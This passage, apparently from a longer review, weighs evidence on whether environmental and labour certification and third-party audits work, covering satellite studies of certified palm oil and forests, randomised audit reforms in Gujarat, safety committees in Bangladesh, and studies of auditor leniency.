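Some of the studies that seem to contradict each other may not, because several were too small to rule out a useful effect. Of the six studies in the 2025 list that found no significant difference, four simply compared certified and uncertified groups, in samples of 72 to 126 plants or companies. Baek (2018), for example, compared 22 certified South Korean facilities with 52 uncertified ones. Even if the standard deviation of emissions were only 50% of the average, and it is probably higher for toxic chemicals, the two groups would have to differ by about 25% of that average for the result to be significant. Baek also compared total kilograms without allowing for the size of the facility, so a large plant that had halved its emissions could still look worse than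 a small one that had done nothing. The result from King and colleagues is harder to discount because they studied thousands of plants.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured, as with the South Korean plants that had cleaner air but higher energy use. Among Indian iron and steel companies, Prasad and Mishra (2017) found that certified companies emitted less carbon dioxide relative to their assets, while Haider and Mishra (2021) found no significant effect on how efficiently companies spent money on energy. Both findings can be right if, for example, a company switches to a cleaner fuel that costs the same.

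The most important difference between these studies is which companies they count as uncertified. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) notes that the vast majority of facilities with all or part of an environmental management system have no third-party certificate, so many of them may end up in the uncertified group. Suppose certified plants cut their emissions by 10 units, plants with an uncertified system by 9, and plants with no system by 1. Certified plants would then have cut 9 units more than plants with no system, 1 more than plants with an uncertified system, and 5 more than an even mix of the two.

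Yin and Schmeidler sort the earlier research along these lines. Potoski and Prakash compared certified plants with all the others, so their estimate combines the effect of having a system with the effect of the audit. King and colleagues are among those who found that certification adds little once a plant has a system. On this reading, the two results of 2005 don't conflict, and most of the benefit comes from work that a company could do without paying an auditor. The evidence is mixed, though, because Yin and Schmeidler also cite two studies in which certified systems outperformed uncertified ones. The certificate would still have some value on this reading, because some companies built a system only because a customer asked for the certificate.

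## Satellite and field measurements of certified forests and farms

Most of the pollution figures in those studies came from the factories themselves. Forest researchers can avoid that problem by using satellite images to check whether trees are standing, without relying on the auditor or the landowner. Several of the studies below use Landsat-based maps, which show yearly tree loss since 2001 in squares of 30 by 30 metres. The maps cover certified and uncertified land in the same way, and they often go back far enough to show whether certified land already differed before certification.

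Satellites can't show what workers earn or whether a grower had permission to clear a patch of land. Rubber and pulpwood plantations can also look like natural forest from above, so researchers have to use other maps to exclude them.

### Who writes the rules

Two schemes account for most of this evidence, and both give campaigners a say over the standard. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) was founded in 1993, the year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a convention to protect tropical forests. Its three chambers have equal votes, so timber companies can't pass a standard on their own. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) reports that two campaigning organisations carried out the early audits in Mexico. The audits were of village communities, which owned most of the certified forests there.

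Companies that grow, trade or sell palm oil negotiate the rules of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) with environmental and social groups. About a fifth of the world's palm oil is RSPO-certified. Growers cannot be certified if they planted on primary forest, or on land of "high conservation value", cleared since November 2005. But for years the standard let them clear logged or degraded forest, and it did not fully prohibit planting on peat, which stores a great deal of carbon. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, attribute this leniency to the compromise that companies and campaigners reached when they revised the rules in 2013.

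### Plantations with little forest left

Carlson and colleagues mapped 2,331 Indonesian oil palm plantations, 163 of which had at least begun certification, and followed them from 2001 to 2015. They matched certified plantations with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes in each group. They estimated that certified plantations lost 6.6% of their forest each year, a third less than the 9.8% they would have lost without certification.

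The effect is large, but it applies to very little forest. When they started the certification process, certified plantations had forest on 1.4% of their land in Sumatra and 3.2% in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. A 10,000-hectare plantation in Kalimantan would have had about 320 hectares of forest, and cutting the yearly loss from 9.8% to 6.6% would save about 10 hectares in the first year. The average uncertified plantation was 36% forest in 2000, so the same reduction on 10,000 hectares of that land would save about 115 hectares.

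Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification had saved 21 square kilometres of forest by 2015. Plantations in Kalimantan and Sumatra lost about 23,900 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015, more than a thousand times as much.

The timing of certification explains much of this. The RSPO certifies a plantation only once it has a working mill, and keeping a mill busy takes a lot of mature palms. Companies also tended to certify their oldest plantations first, and each certified fewer than one a year. No plantation that began planting after 2008 had a certificate by March 2017. By 2015, certified plantations had lost 84% of the forest they had in 2000, compared with 38% for uncertified ones. Carlson and colleagues report that about 97% of the loss on certified plantations came before certification began, although by their own totals (91 of 1,657 square kilometres lost afterwards)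 the share is closer to 95%.

Some of the early clearing may have been a response to the scheme. For their main estimate, Carlson and colleagues matched plantations on their clearing up to 2008. When they matched them only up to 2003, the year before the RSPO was founded, they found that future certificate holders had cleared 36% more forest than their matches four to eight years before certification. The later reduction shrank to 20% and was no longer statistically significant. Companies may have rushed to clear land before the rules applied to them, or they may have been at the stage when any new plantation clears land. If they did rush, the usual baseline overstates the benefit of certification, because it leaves out clearing caused by the prospect of a certificate.

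The one-third reduction also depends on the region and on how forest is defined. It appears in Kalimantan but not clearly in Sumatra, and only for dense forest, where the canopy covers more than 90% of the ground. When Carlson and colleagues counted more open woodland as forest too, they found no significant effect. They found none on peatland either, but those samples were small. Certified plantations had fewer fires, but that difference began years before certification.

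It is harder to establish whether growers broke the rules. Certified plantations lost 23 square kilometres of primary forest after they started the certification process, which looks like a breach of the ban. But the satellite map may not match what auditors classify as primary forest, and growers don't have to publish the boundaries of the areas they are supposed to protect. The satellite evidence therefore can't distinguish policy-practice decoupling from clearing that the standard allowed. Carlson told Mongabay, in *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017), that the rules as then written were not sufficient for companies that had promised zero deforestation.

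### Certified forests in Mexico and elsewhere

The best-known study of the FSC, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter 2018), compared certified Mexican forests with similar uncertified ones before and after certification. It found no detectable effect on deforestation, even with different time lags and subgroups.

Their 2015 working paper reached the same conclusion and shows that there was little deforestation for certification to reduce. It covers 64 certified forests and 2,946 uncertified ones from 2001 to 2012. Both groups lost about 0.1% of their area a year. Early campaigns for certification had concentrated on forests that were already well managed and avoided those with serious deforestation or illegal logging. Certified forests were also farther from cities, and there is usually less pressure to clear remote land.

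The matched comparison of 64 forests found no clear effect of certification on clearing, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. Certification is associated with extra clearing of 0.03% of a forest's area a year, with a standard error of the same size. The 95% range therefore runs from about −0.03% to +0.09%, or from roughly a quarter less clearing than average to about 80% more. The researchers had to measure whole forests even where the certificate covered only part of one, which could dilute an effect inside the certified part. But this meant they would also have counted any clearing that an owner moved to the uncertified part.

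Many of the Mexican certificates later lapsed. Blackman and colleagues found no significant change in clearing either when a certificate began or when it ended. The lapses therefore can't be used to test whether good habits outlast the pressure to comply, as proposed earlier, because clearing could also have stayed the same if the certificates never had any effect.

FSC certification seems to have had more effect in Kalimantan. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) used village-level data and estimated that certification of logging concessions reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Certification also reduced air pollution by 31%, but it increased "perforation", the small gaps inside a forest, by an average of 4 square kilometres.

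The difference between the two results may partly reflect the low rate of deforestation in Mexico. At 0.1% a year, a Mexican forest would lose less than 1% of its area in eight years, so certification could not have reduced the loss by 5 percentage points there. But pressure on the forest may not be the whole explanation. Blackman and colleagues cite satellite studies of Peru and Cameroon that also found no effect of FSC certification on deforestation, though these compared forests at a single point in time and so controlled less well for selection effects.

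Field measurements can detect damage that satellites miss. In northern Honduras, according to the same review, Kukkonen and colleagues (2008) found that certified forest plots used more environmentally friendly logging practices than conventional plots but had fewer young trees growing back. This looks like means-ends decoupling, since better practices did not lead to better regrowth. In the Brazilian Amazon, Barbosa de Lima and colleagues (2009) found that certification had only minor effects, which they attributed to the best-run forests being the ones that sought certificates.

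Evidence on other crops is also mixed. Carlson and colleagues cite studies of coffee, logging and timber plantations that found certification reduced deforestation by 2% to 25%, and others of coffee and logging that found no effect.

### Clearing that moves elsewhere

When a certified company spares one patch of forest, it or someone else may clear another. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, describe several ways this could happen. The company can shift money and equipment to a plantation it hasn't certified. A certified mill with fewer palms of its own than planned may pay neighbouring farmers more for their fruit, which encourages them to plant more. Companies seeking unforested land may also drive up its price, leaving forested land as the cheaper option for others.

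Certification can also protect forest beyond the certified plantation. The RSPO asks certified mills to buy fruit only from legal sources, which makes illegally planted palms less profitable for farmers nearby. Neighbouring companies may copy what certified ones do.

Heilmayr and colleagues tracked forested points on a two-kilometre grid across the areas that supply Kalimantan's palm oil mills to find out which effects were stronger. From 2009 to 2016, these spillovers reduced clearing in the state forest estate and increased it on land zoned for farming. Certification therefore seems to have changed behaviour by helping the government enforce its land-use plan. But when Heilmayr and colleagues combined the spillovers with the clearing that certification directly prevented, the total effect was statistically insignificant and tiny compared with all the deforestation in Kalimantan's oil palm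 concessions.

Indonesian law may add to the displacement. Companies must use all the arable land they lease, including land under forest, so a grower that protects a forest can breach its lease. Carlson and colleagues suggest that RSPO members may avoid forested leases or give up the forested parts. The certified plantation would then have no deforestation on record, and whoever took over the forested land would decide whether to clear it.

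### Compliance when there is little to give up

By 2018 many palm oil companies had gone beyond the RSPO's older rules and promised to stop buying from growers who cleared any forest. These promises are company policies rather than certificates, but they show how easily full compliance can be mistaken for an effect. Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, traced which plantations were linked to mills owned by companies with these policies. Those plantations lost forest at 0.48% a year between 2018 and 2020, compared with 7.1% from 2001 to 2012, so an auditor checking compliance would have passed nearly all of them, whether or not the policies had caused the decline.

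Plantations linked to mills whose owners had made no promise improved almost as much, from 7.12% to 0.62%. Stigler and colleagues conclude that the promises had no additional effect. They point out that growers had already cleared most of the accessible forest, palm oil prices were low, and the government had restricted new plantations.

Their data can't support a much stronger conclusion. Had the plantations covered by a promise followed the same trend as the others, they would have lost about 0.6% a year, so even a complete halt to clearing would have been an effect of −0.6 percentage points, smaller than the standard error of 0.67. The study shows that there was little clearing left to prevent, but not how growers would behave if palm oil prices rose and they still had forest to clear. Stigler and colleagues make a similar point and argue that companies should therefore keep their promises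 in place.

### Whether votes for campaigners made a difference

*Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the most critical assessment of schemes like the FSC and the RSPO. Its publisher, the non-profit MSI Integrity, spent ten years studying schemes that companies and campaigners govern together, and the report covers 40 of them, including these two. It concludes that such schemes are useful for learning and building trust but have failed to protect human rights.

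MSI Integrity's main criticism is that the people a scheme is meant to protect, such as farm workers or villagers, rarely have a vote in governing it. Nearly all the schemes had both companies and campaign groups on their governing bodies, but only 13% included the people they were meant to protect, and never as a majority. Campaign groups usually had less money and staff than the companies, and needed the companies' agreement to pass reforms. Most schemes did not require unannounced audits, and only half of those that monitored their members published the reports online. Of the eight supply-chain schemes that MSI Integrity examined closely on pay, more than half encouraged or mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

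These are serious weaknesses in the rules, but MSI Integrity did not compare these schemes with similar ones in which campaigners lack a vote. It also found little evidence of benefit partly because few schemes had looked for any. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect.

Nordén and colleagues (2015), whom Blackman and colleagues cite, come closer to comparing schemes. They used Swedish government inspection records to study forests certified by the FSC and by PEFC, a rival scheme that forest owners founded. Neither certificate reduced breaches of the rules for areas of high conservation value, so the results show no sign that the FSC's voting system made its members more careful. The comparison is imperfect, however, because MSI Integrity also counts PEFC among the 40.

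The RSPO's standard became stricter in late 2018, when it began to require growers to identify and conserve forests that store a lot of carbon. Both campaigners and companies that needed to honour their own promises had pressed for tougher rules, so the change can't be credited to the votes alone. Deforestation had also just fallen on plantations of every kind, which makes the effect of the change hard to measure.

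The RSPO also publishes audit reports that show the boundaries of certified plantations, in a country where companies tend to keep such information secret. Carlson and colleagues relied on those boundaries for their study. If growers also had to publish the boundaries of their protected areas, anyone with satellite images could check whether the trees inside were still standing.

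## Randomised experiments with auditors and factories

Randomised experiments can deal with the unmeasured differences that matching and regression miss. If researchers randomly choose which factories get a treatment, the treated and untreated factories should be similar on average in everything else, including how conscientious their managers are.

No randomised trial of voluntary certification is known as of 2026. Such a trial would be awkward to run because researchers can't require factories to volunteer, but they could pay the audit fees of half the applicants, chosen by lot. A scheme could also admit applicants in random order, with those still waiting as the comparison group. The two most relevant field experiments tested something close to certification. One changed how auditors were chosen and paid in India, where the law required the audits. In the other, foreign customers enforced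 a safety law on garment factories in Bangladesh.

### The audit market in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has about 5% of the country's population and 19% of its registered manufacturing output. Since 1996, its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Normally, the plant chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report the readings to the plant and the regulator.

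Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could be barred from auditing. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

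### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reformed system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and kept the other 240 in the ordinary one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.

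The fourth change, made in the second year, tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The auditors there had no warning of this, so the comparison shows how they normally worked.

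### Reported readings and true ones

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in a plant's boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the back-checks put only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were.

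Most of the cluster just inside the limit disappeared when the plants were remeasured, so it came from the auditors' reporting and not from plants doing exactly enough to pass. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a figure slightly below the limit than to measure and document a very low one. A plant that had cleaned up thoroughly could therefore get much the same report as one that had done nothing.

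In the ordinary system, about 56% of readings across all pollutants were actually within the limits, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant. The reforms reduced the share of false passes, which was 29 percentage points, by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particulate readings auditors reported in the reformed system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

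Some audit firms worked under both systems, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the ordinary system. The improvement therefore can't have come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Firms that filed false reports for paying clients could audit properly when they had a reason to.

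### How much the plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had filed audit reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ) lower in the reformed group, with a standard error of 0.099. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.02 to one of about 0.41, so the true effect could be substantial or close to nothing.

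At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre in the back-checks, with a standard deviation of 203. The legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would leave an average plant at almost five times the limit. The share of all readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

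The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was close to zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also contributed a good deal to the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect shrank to 0.11, with a standard error of 0.058. They argue against the cap because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average. That seems reasonable, but the evidence that plants changed is much weaker than the evidence that auditors did.

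The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. The estimated effect is near zero for roughly the cleaner three-quarters of the range and exceeds half a standard deviation near the top, although none of these separate estimates is statistically significant. The likely explanation is that honest audits made every violator easier to detect, but only the worst were likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading of up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit.

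### Which reform did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately and doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor whom nobody checks can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with next year's business. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

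The timing of the results hints at the separate effects. Auditors in the reformed system reported more pollution from the first season, before their pay depended on accuracy. Their reported readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when they began to be paid for accuracy, with no similar jump in the ordinary system. But every auditor in the reformed system switched to the new pay at the same time, so something else that affected only that group could have caused the jump.

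Higher pay is unlikely to be the main reason. The reformed system paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the ordinary one, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor who had been inventing readings would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more to take real ones. If nobody had been checking, such an auditor would, on average, have made more money by keeping the extra fee and continuing to invent readings.

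*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a later experiment, tests whether it matters more who chooses the auditor or who pays, which the Gujarat study couldn't do. Participants acted as auditors of a supplier's social responsibility practices, with money at stake. They were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially when the information they saw suggested poor practices. They were no more lenient when the supplier paid them but didn't choose them. Participants seem to have been returning the favour of being chosen; they did not persuade themselves that the supplier was better than the information suggested.

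If this holds for professional auditors, a scheme could let companies keep paying for their audits but not choose their auditors, which would be simpler than setting up a central fund. But returning a favour in an experiment is very different from depending on a client for years of income. The fees in Gujarat also had to rise before they covered the cost of the work.

### What carries over to voluntary schemes

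The law required the Gujarat audits, and the regulator behind them could cut off a plant's utilities, whereas a voluntary scheme can only withdraw a certificate. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants at least once.

The results for auditors should carry over to voluntary certification better than those for plants, because ISO 14001 auditors have the same conflict of interest, but the improvement may be smaller. Gujarat's ordinary audits were so poor that almost any serious check would have improved them, and there is less room to improve a scheme whose auditors already visit sites and take measurements.

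Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year. Some claimed the rule didn't apply to them, and others risked a penalty. When Duflo and colleagues looked only at plants that filed reports, the effect on pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suspect that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system avoided filing, which would make the remaining ones look cleaner. Such plants could avoid a voluntary audit even more easily.

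The regulator later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the board approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and put them into effect in January 2015. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the economists' research network, describes the new rules as part of what the experiment had tested. Neither source lists the bonus for accuracy among the changes. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits could fade, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

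The researchers ran a parallel experiment in which the regulator inspected some plants more often. Their grant report, reposted by Grantome, calls the improvements costly because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300 for the audit reforms, but they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

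### Customers as enforcers in Bangladesh

In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government then required every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers, but it did little to enforce the rule. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 foreign clothing buyers including Walmart and Gap, promised to enforce it on their suppliers. The Alliance was separate from the Bangladesh Accord, an agreement between mainly European buyers and labour unions.

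The Alliance did not issue certificates, and it enforced rules set by law. But the pressure to comply came from customers, much as it does when a car maker requires its suppliers to become certified. A factory that failed to comply with an Alliance programme lost access to all 29 buyers, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in this way over five and a half years.

The Alliance could not start its committee programme everywhere at once, so Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, randomly chose 41 of 84 factories to begin immediately while the other 43 waited. The Alliance gave four committee members at each factory two days of training and had the committee plan the activities the law required. For six months, the factory then had to send evidence of each activity within a few days of carrying it out. The Alliance followed up with phone calls and site visits, some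 of them unannounced.

Boudreau's own team visited each factory at the start, after about five months and after nine or ten months. At the first visit, all but one of the factories had a committee, at least on paper, and the Alliance had already verified that the committees were properly formed. Yet one committee in ten had never met, and only 15% of committees had ever carried out a risk assessment, which the law required every quarter.

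### What changed and what did not

By the second visit, 56% of the committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of those still waiting. They also met about 54% more often. The factories in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of compliance with the law.

The factories also became slightly safer, scoring 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of safety conditions and awareness. Workers were 9% to 18% more likely to be wearing the right protective equipment or using machines with proper guards. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%, although that estimate is marginally significant and covers only 62 factories.

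Injuries in the factories' official registers went up by about a quarter, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was all in minor injuries, and Boudreau thinks stronger committees made people more willing to report them.

Boudreau found no significant effect on wages or employment, and no sign that stronger committees reduced output per hour. Factories in the programme were no quicker to complete the repairs required after the Alliance's building inspections. Many of the outstanding repairs needed large investments, so a committee may have found it much easier to get workers to wear gloves than to get a new staircase built.

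The visits by Boudreau's team also served as a check on the Alliance's records. Of the 36 factories that had started the programme in time, 13 had committees that hadn't carried out a risk assessment by the second visit, though the Alliance's records showed that they had. Boudreau's team concluded that a couple of factories had falsified the record, and that in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance had no need to please the factories, since its members were the factories' customers, but it could still be fooled, probably because it relied so heavily on documents the factories sent in.

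### The better-managed factories responded

Boudreau split the factories in half by how often their managers met with workers about production, her rough measure of good management. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by only 0.08 in the other half, where the effect could easily be zero. The safety index also rose more in the better-managed half (0.23 versus 0.06), but that difference is not statistically significant. In the poorly managed factories, workers' job satisfaction and well-being fell in the first few months.

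This result calls for some caution. Boudreau had planned to divide the factories in four ways, and she gave this division the most space because it showed the most compelling pattern. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that the routines a standard requires will help companies that lack the skill to follow the rules. The Alliance supplied training, a template for the plan and months of reminders, but the factories that most needed this help seem to have gained the least from it.

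In Gujarat, by contrast, the worst polluters improved most. The two results are compatible if a factory needs both a reason and the ability to change. The dirtiest Gujarat plants faced by far the heaviest penalties. In Bangladesh every factory faced the same threat of losing its customers, so differences in management may have mattered more.

Three or four months after the intensive monitoring ended, the factories in the programme were still 0.22 standard deviations ahead on compliance. Their lead on safety had roughly halved, to 0.08, and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the factories still waiting had also improved. These results don't show that the committees had become a habit, because the factories still had good reason to keep the committees meeting. The factories still sold to the same buyers, and the Alliance audited 15% of them in the six months after the programme.

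## Studies of audit records and of auditors at work

Back-checks like those in Gujarat are expensive and rare. A cheaper method is to obtain an audit company's files and check whether the number of violations it records depends on which auditors it sends. Such files cover thousands of factories but contain no independent measurement to show which auditors were right.

### The same factory with different auditors

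Much of this evidence comes from social auditing, the inspection of working conditions at suppliers. Human Rights Watch cites an industry estimate that social auditing has revenue of at least $300 million a year.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 audits that one of the largest social auditing companies carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Most of these audits tested factories against a brand's code of conduct and did not lead to a certificate. Only 751 followed an outside scheme's protocol, and leaving them out made little difference to the results. But the auditors did much the same work as certification auditors do. They visited factories, compared them with a written standard and reported what was wrong.

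Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit and a maximum of 75. Short and colleagues compared each factory only with itself on other visits, so lasting differences between factories can't explain their results. They also adjusted for the year, the size of the audit team and how many times the company had audited the factory before. The company told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. If so, it didn't send its best-trained auditors to factories just when conditions there were worse.

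Teams recorded more violations when their members had taken more of the company's own courses, which taught skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll. Seven extra courses were associated with about one extra violation, while a graduate degree made no detectable difference. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, but the coefficients imply that this gain levels off after roughly nine years with the company.

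Mixed and all-female audit teams recorded 5% to 7% more violations than all-male teams. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories are women, who talk more openly to female auditors, while male managers may be more guarded with them. Short and colleagues had no data on the factories' workforces, so they couldn't test this explanation.

Audit teams recorded 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may look in the same places as last time, or they may have become friendly with the factory's managers. Few of the audit company managers whom Short and colleagues interviewed worried about this. Several pointed out that an auditor who knows the factory works faster, which makes the audit cheaper.

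Finally, teams recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid. Each of these differences is modest, but they multiply. Compare a well-trained, mixed team that is new to the factory and paid by the buyer with an all-male team that has taken seven fewer courses, includes a returning auditor and is paid by the factory. If the effects are independent, the second team will record

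0.92 × 0.96 × (1 / 1.07) × (1 / 1.02⁷) ≈ 0.72

times as many violations as the first. Where the first team would record 6.5, the second would record about 4.7.

The 8% may understate the problem in certification, because in these audits buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who paid. A factory seeking an ISO 14001 certificate both chooses and pays its auditor, and that combination made participants lenient in the laboratory experiment described earlier.

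### Independent auditors and the buyer's own staff

Palmarozzo (2023), in a chapter of *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* written with Short and Toffel, reports that a global apparel brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside audit firms did. This suggests that independence is not all that matters. If it were, the outside firms should have found more, because the brand profits from cheap production and may not want to know how its suppliers achieve it.

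Palmarozzo and her co-authors distinguish "shilling", in which an auditor covers up for the factory, from "shirking", in which the auditor cuts corners to save money. Independence remedies shilling, but it can make shirking easier because nobody watches the auditor closely. The brand's own staff may also have been more thorough because the brand wanted to avoid a scandal.

Outside firms did better in markets where the brand also sent its own auditors. They also did better when a different firm had done the previous audit, beyond the effect of sending a different person. People who rely on a certificate, such as customers and neighbours, usually have no auditors of their own.

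### Competition among emissions testers

Rotation works against the auditor's wish to keep a client. Competition should strengthen that wish, as Strausz's model predicted. The best evidence comes from New York State, where the law requires car emissions tests and private garages carry them out. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can attract customers by being lenient but not by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A regular customer can be worth over $2,000 a year in servicing and repairs.

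Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Cars passed about 93% of the tests. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjustment for the neighbourhood and for each car's age, mileage and model. Since cars failed only about 7% of the tests, 0.07 points is equivalent to about one in every hundred failures. The first rival raised the pass rate by roughly three times as much.

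Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at the 442 facilities in the study that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, and had no customers to lose. Rivals also made no clear difference to pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around. New garages, which still had to win customers, responded to rivals several times as strongly as established ones. These findings make it less likely that garages in crowded areas had higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better repairs.

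The clearest sign of manipulation is that competition between testers raised pass rates mainly for older cars, where the rules made cheating easier. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, for example by disconnecting the battery, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks in cars from model year 2000 or earlier, but only one in newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

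No one retested the cars, so Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from these patterns. An innocent explanation seems unlikely, since it would have to account for the fleets, the luxury cars and the change in 2001. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, also found a suspiciously abrupt drop in the number of emissions test results at the legal limit, much as auditors' readings in Gujarat had clustered just inside the limit there. When the state tightened its standards, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

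Car owners could shop for a lenient garage but couldn't avoid the test, whereas an organisation in a voluntary scheme can shop for a lenient auditor and can also avoid the audit altogether. New York also supervised its testers fairly actively. In 2010 it audited every facility at least once, sometimes undercover, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. On the other hand, garages earned much more from repairs than from tests, which gave them a reason to please customers. Accredited ISO auditors have one reason fewer to please a client, because they are banned from selling consultancy.

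### What thirty records can reveal

Even an auditor with no wish to please the client can read only some of the records. Suppose the paint factory has several thousand entries in its inspection logs and 2% of them are false. If the auditor picks 30 at random, the chance of seeing at least one false entry is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The auditor is therefore more likely than not to see only honest entries. The chance depends heavily on how common the false entries are and how many the auditor reads:

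| Entries read | 0.5% false | 2% false | 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 45% | 96% |
| 60 | 26% | 70% | over 99% |
| 150 | 53% | 95% | over 99% |

If an auditor checks 30 entries and finds none false, that is good evidence that fewer than about one in ten of all entries are false, but not that the rate is much lower. If 2% of entries are false, the auditor has to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, 30 entries take two and a half hours and 150 take twelve and a half, which is more than a working day on one requirement of the standard.

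These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false entry. If 2% of entries are false, an auditor who recognises only half of the false ones has a 26% chance of catching any by checking 30 entries. Training can improve those odds, which may be why the teams that had taken more courses found more violations.

Knowing which entries to check can help even more. Suppose all the false entries come from the night shift, which makes a tenth of all entries, and one in five of its entries is false. An auditor who reads 30 night-shift entries is almost certain to find a false one, while an auditor who reads only day-shift entries will find none.

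Random selection matters as much as sample size. If the auditor asks the manager to bring 30 logs, the manager can bring 30 good ones, and would do the same if asked for 150. But the manager can do this only if he knows which entries are false, so the auditor might still catch a supervisor who has deceived the manager too.

### Announced and unannounced visits

Advance notice lets a factory improve all its records before auditors draw a sample. If 2% of the entries are false and the manager replaces three-quarters of those before the visit, the chance that a sample of 30 entries includes a false one falls from 45% to 14%. Notice also gives the manager time to unblock the emergency exits or tell some workers to stay at home.

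In the data from Short and colleagues, factories usually had several weeks' notice of an announced audit. Surprisingly, unannounced audits recorded an average of only 0.2 more violations, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The margin of error runs from no difference to about 0.4 more violations.

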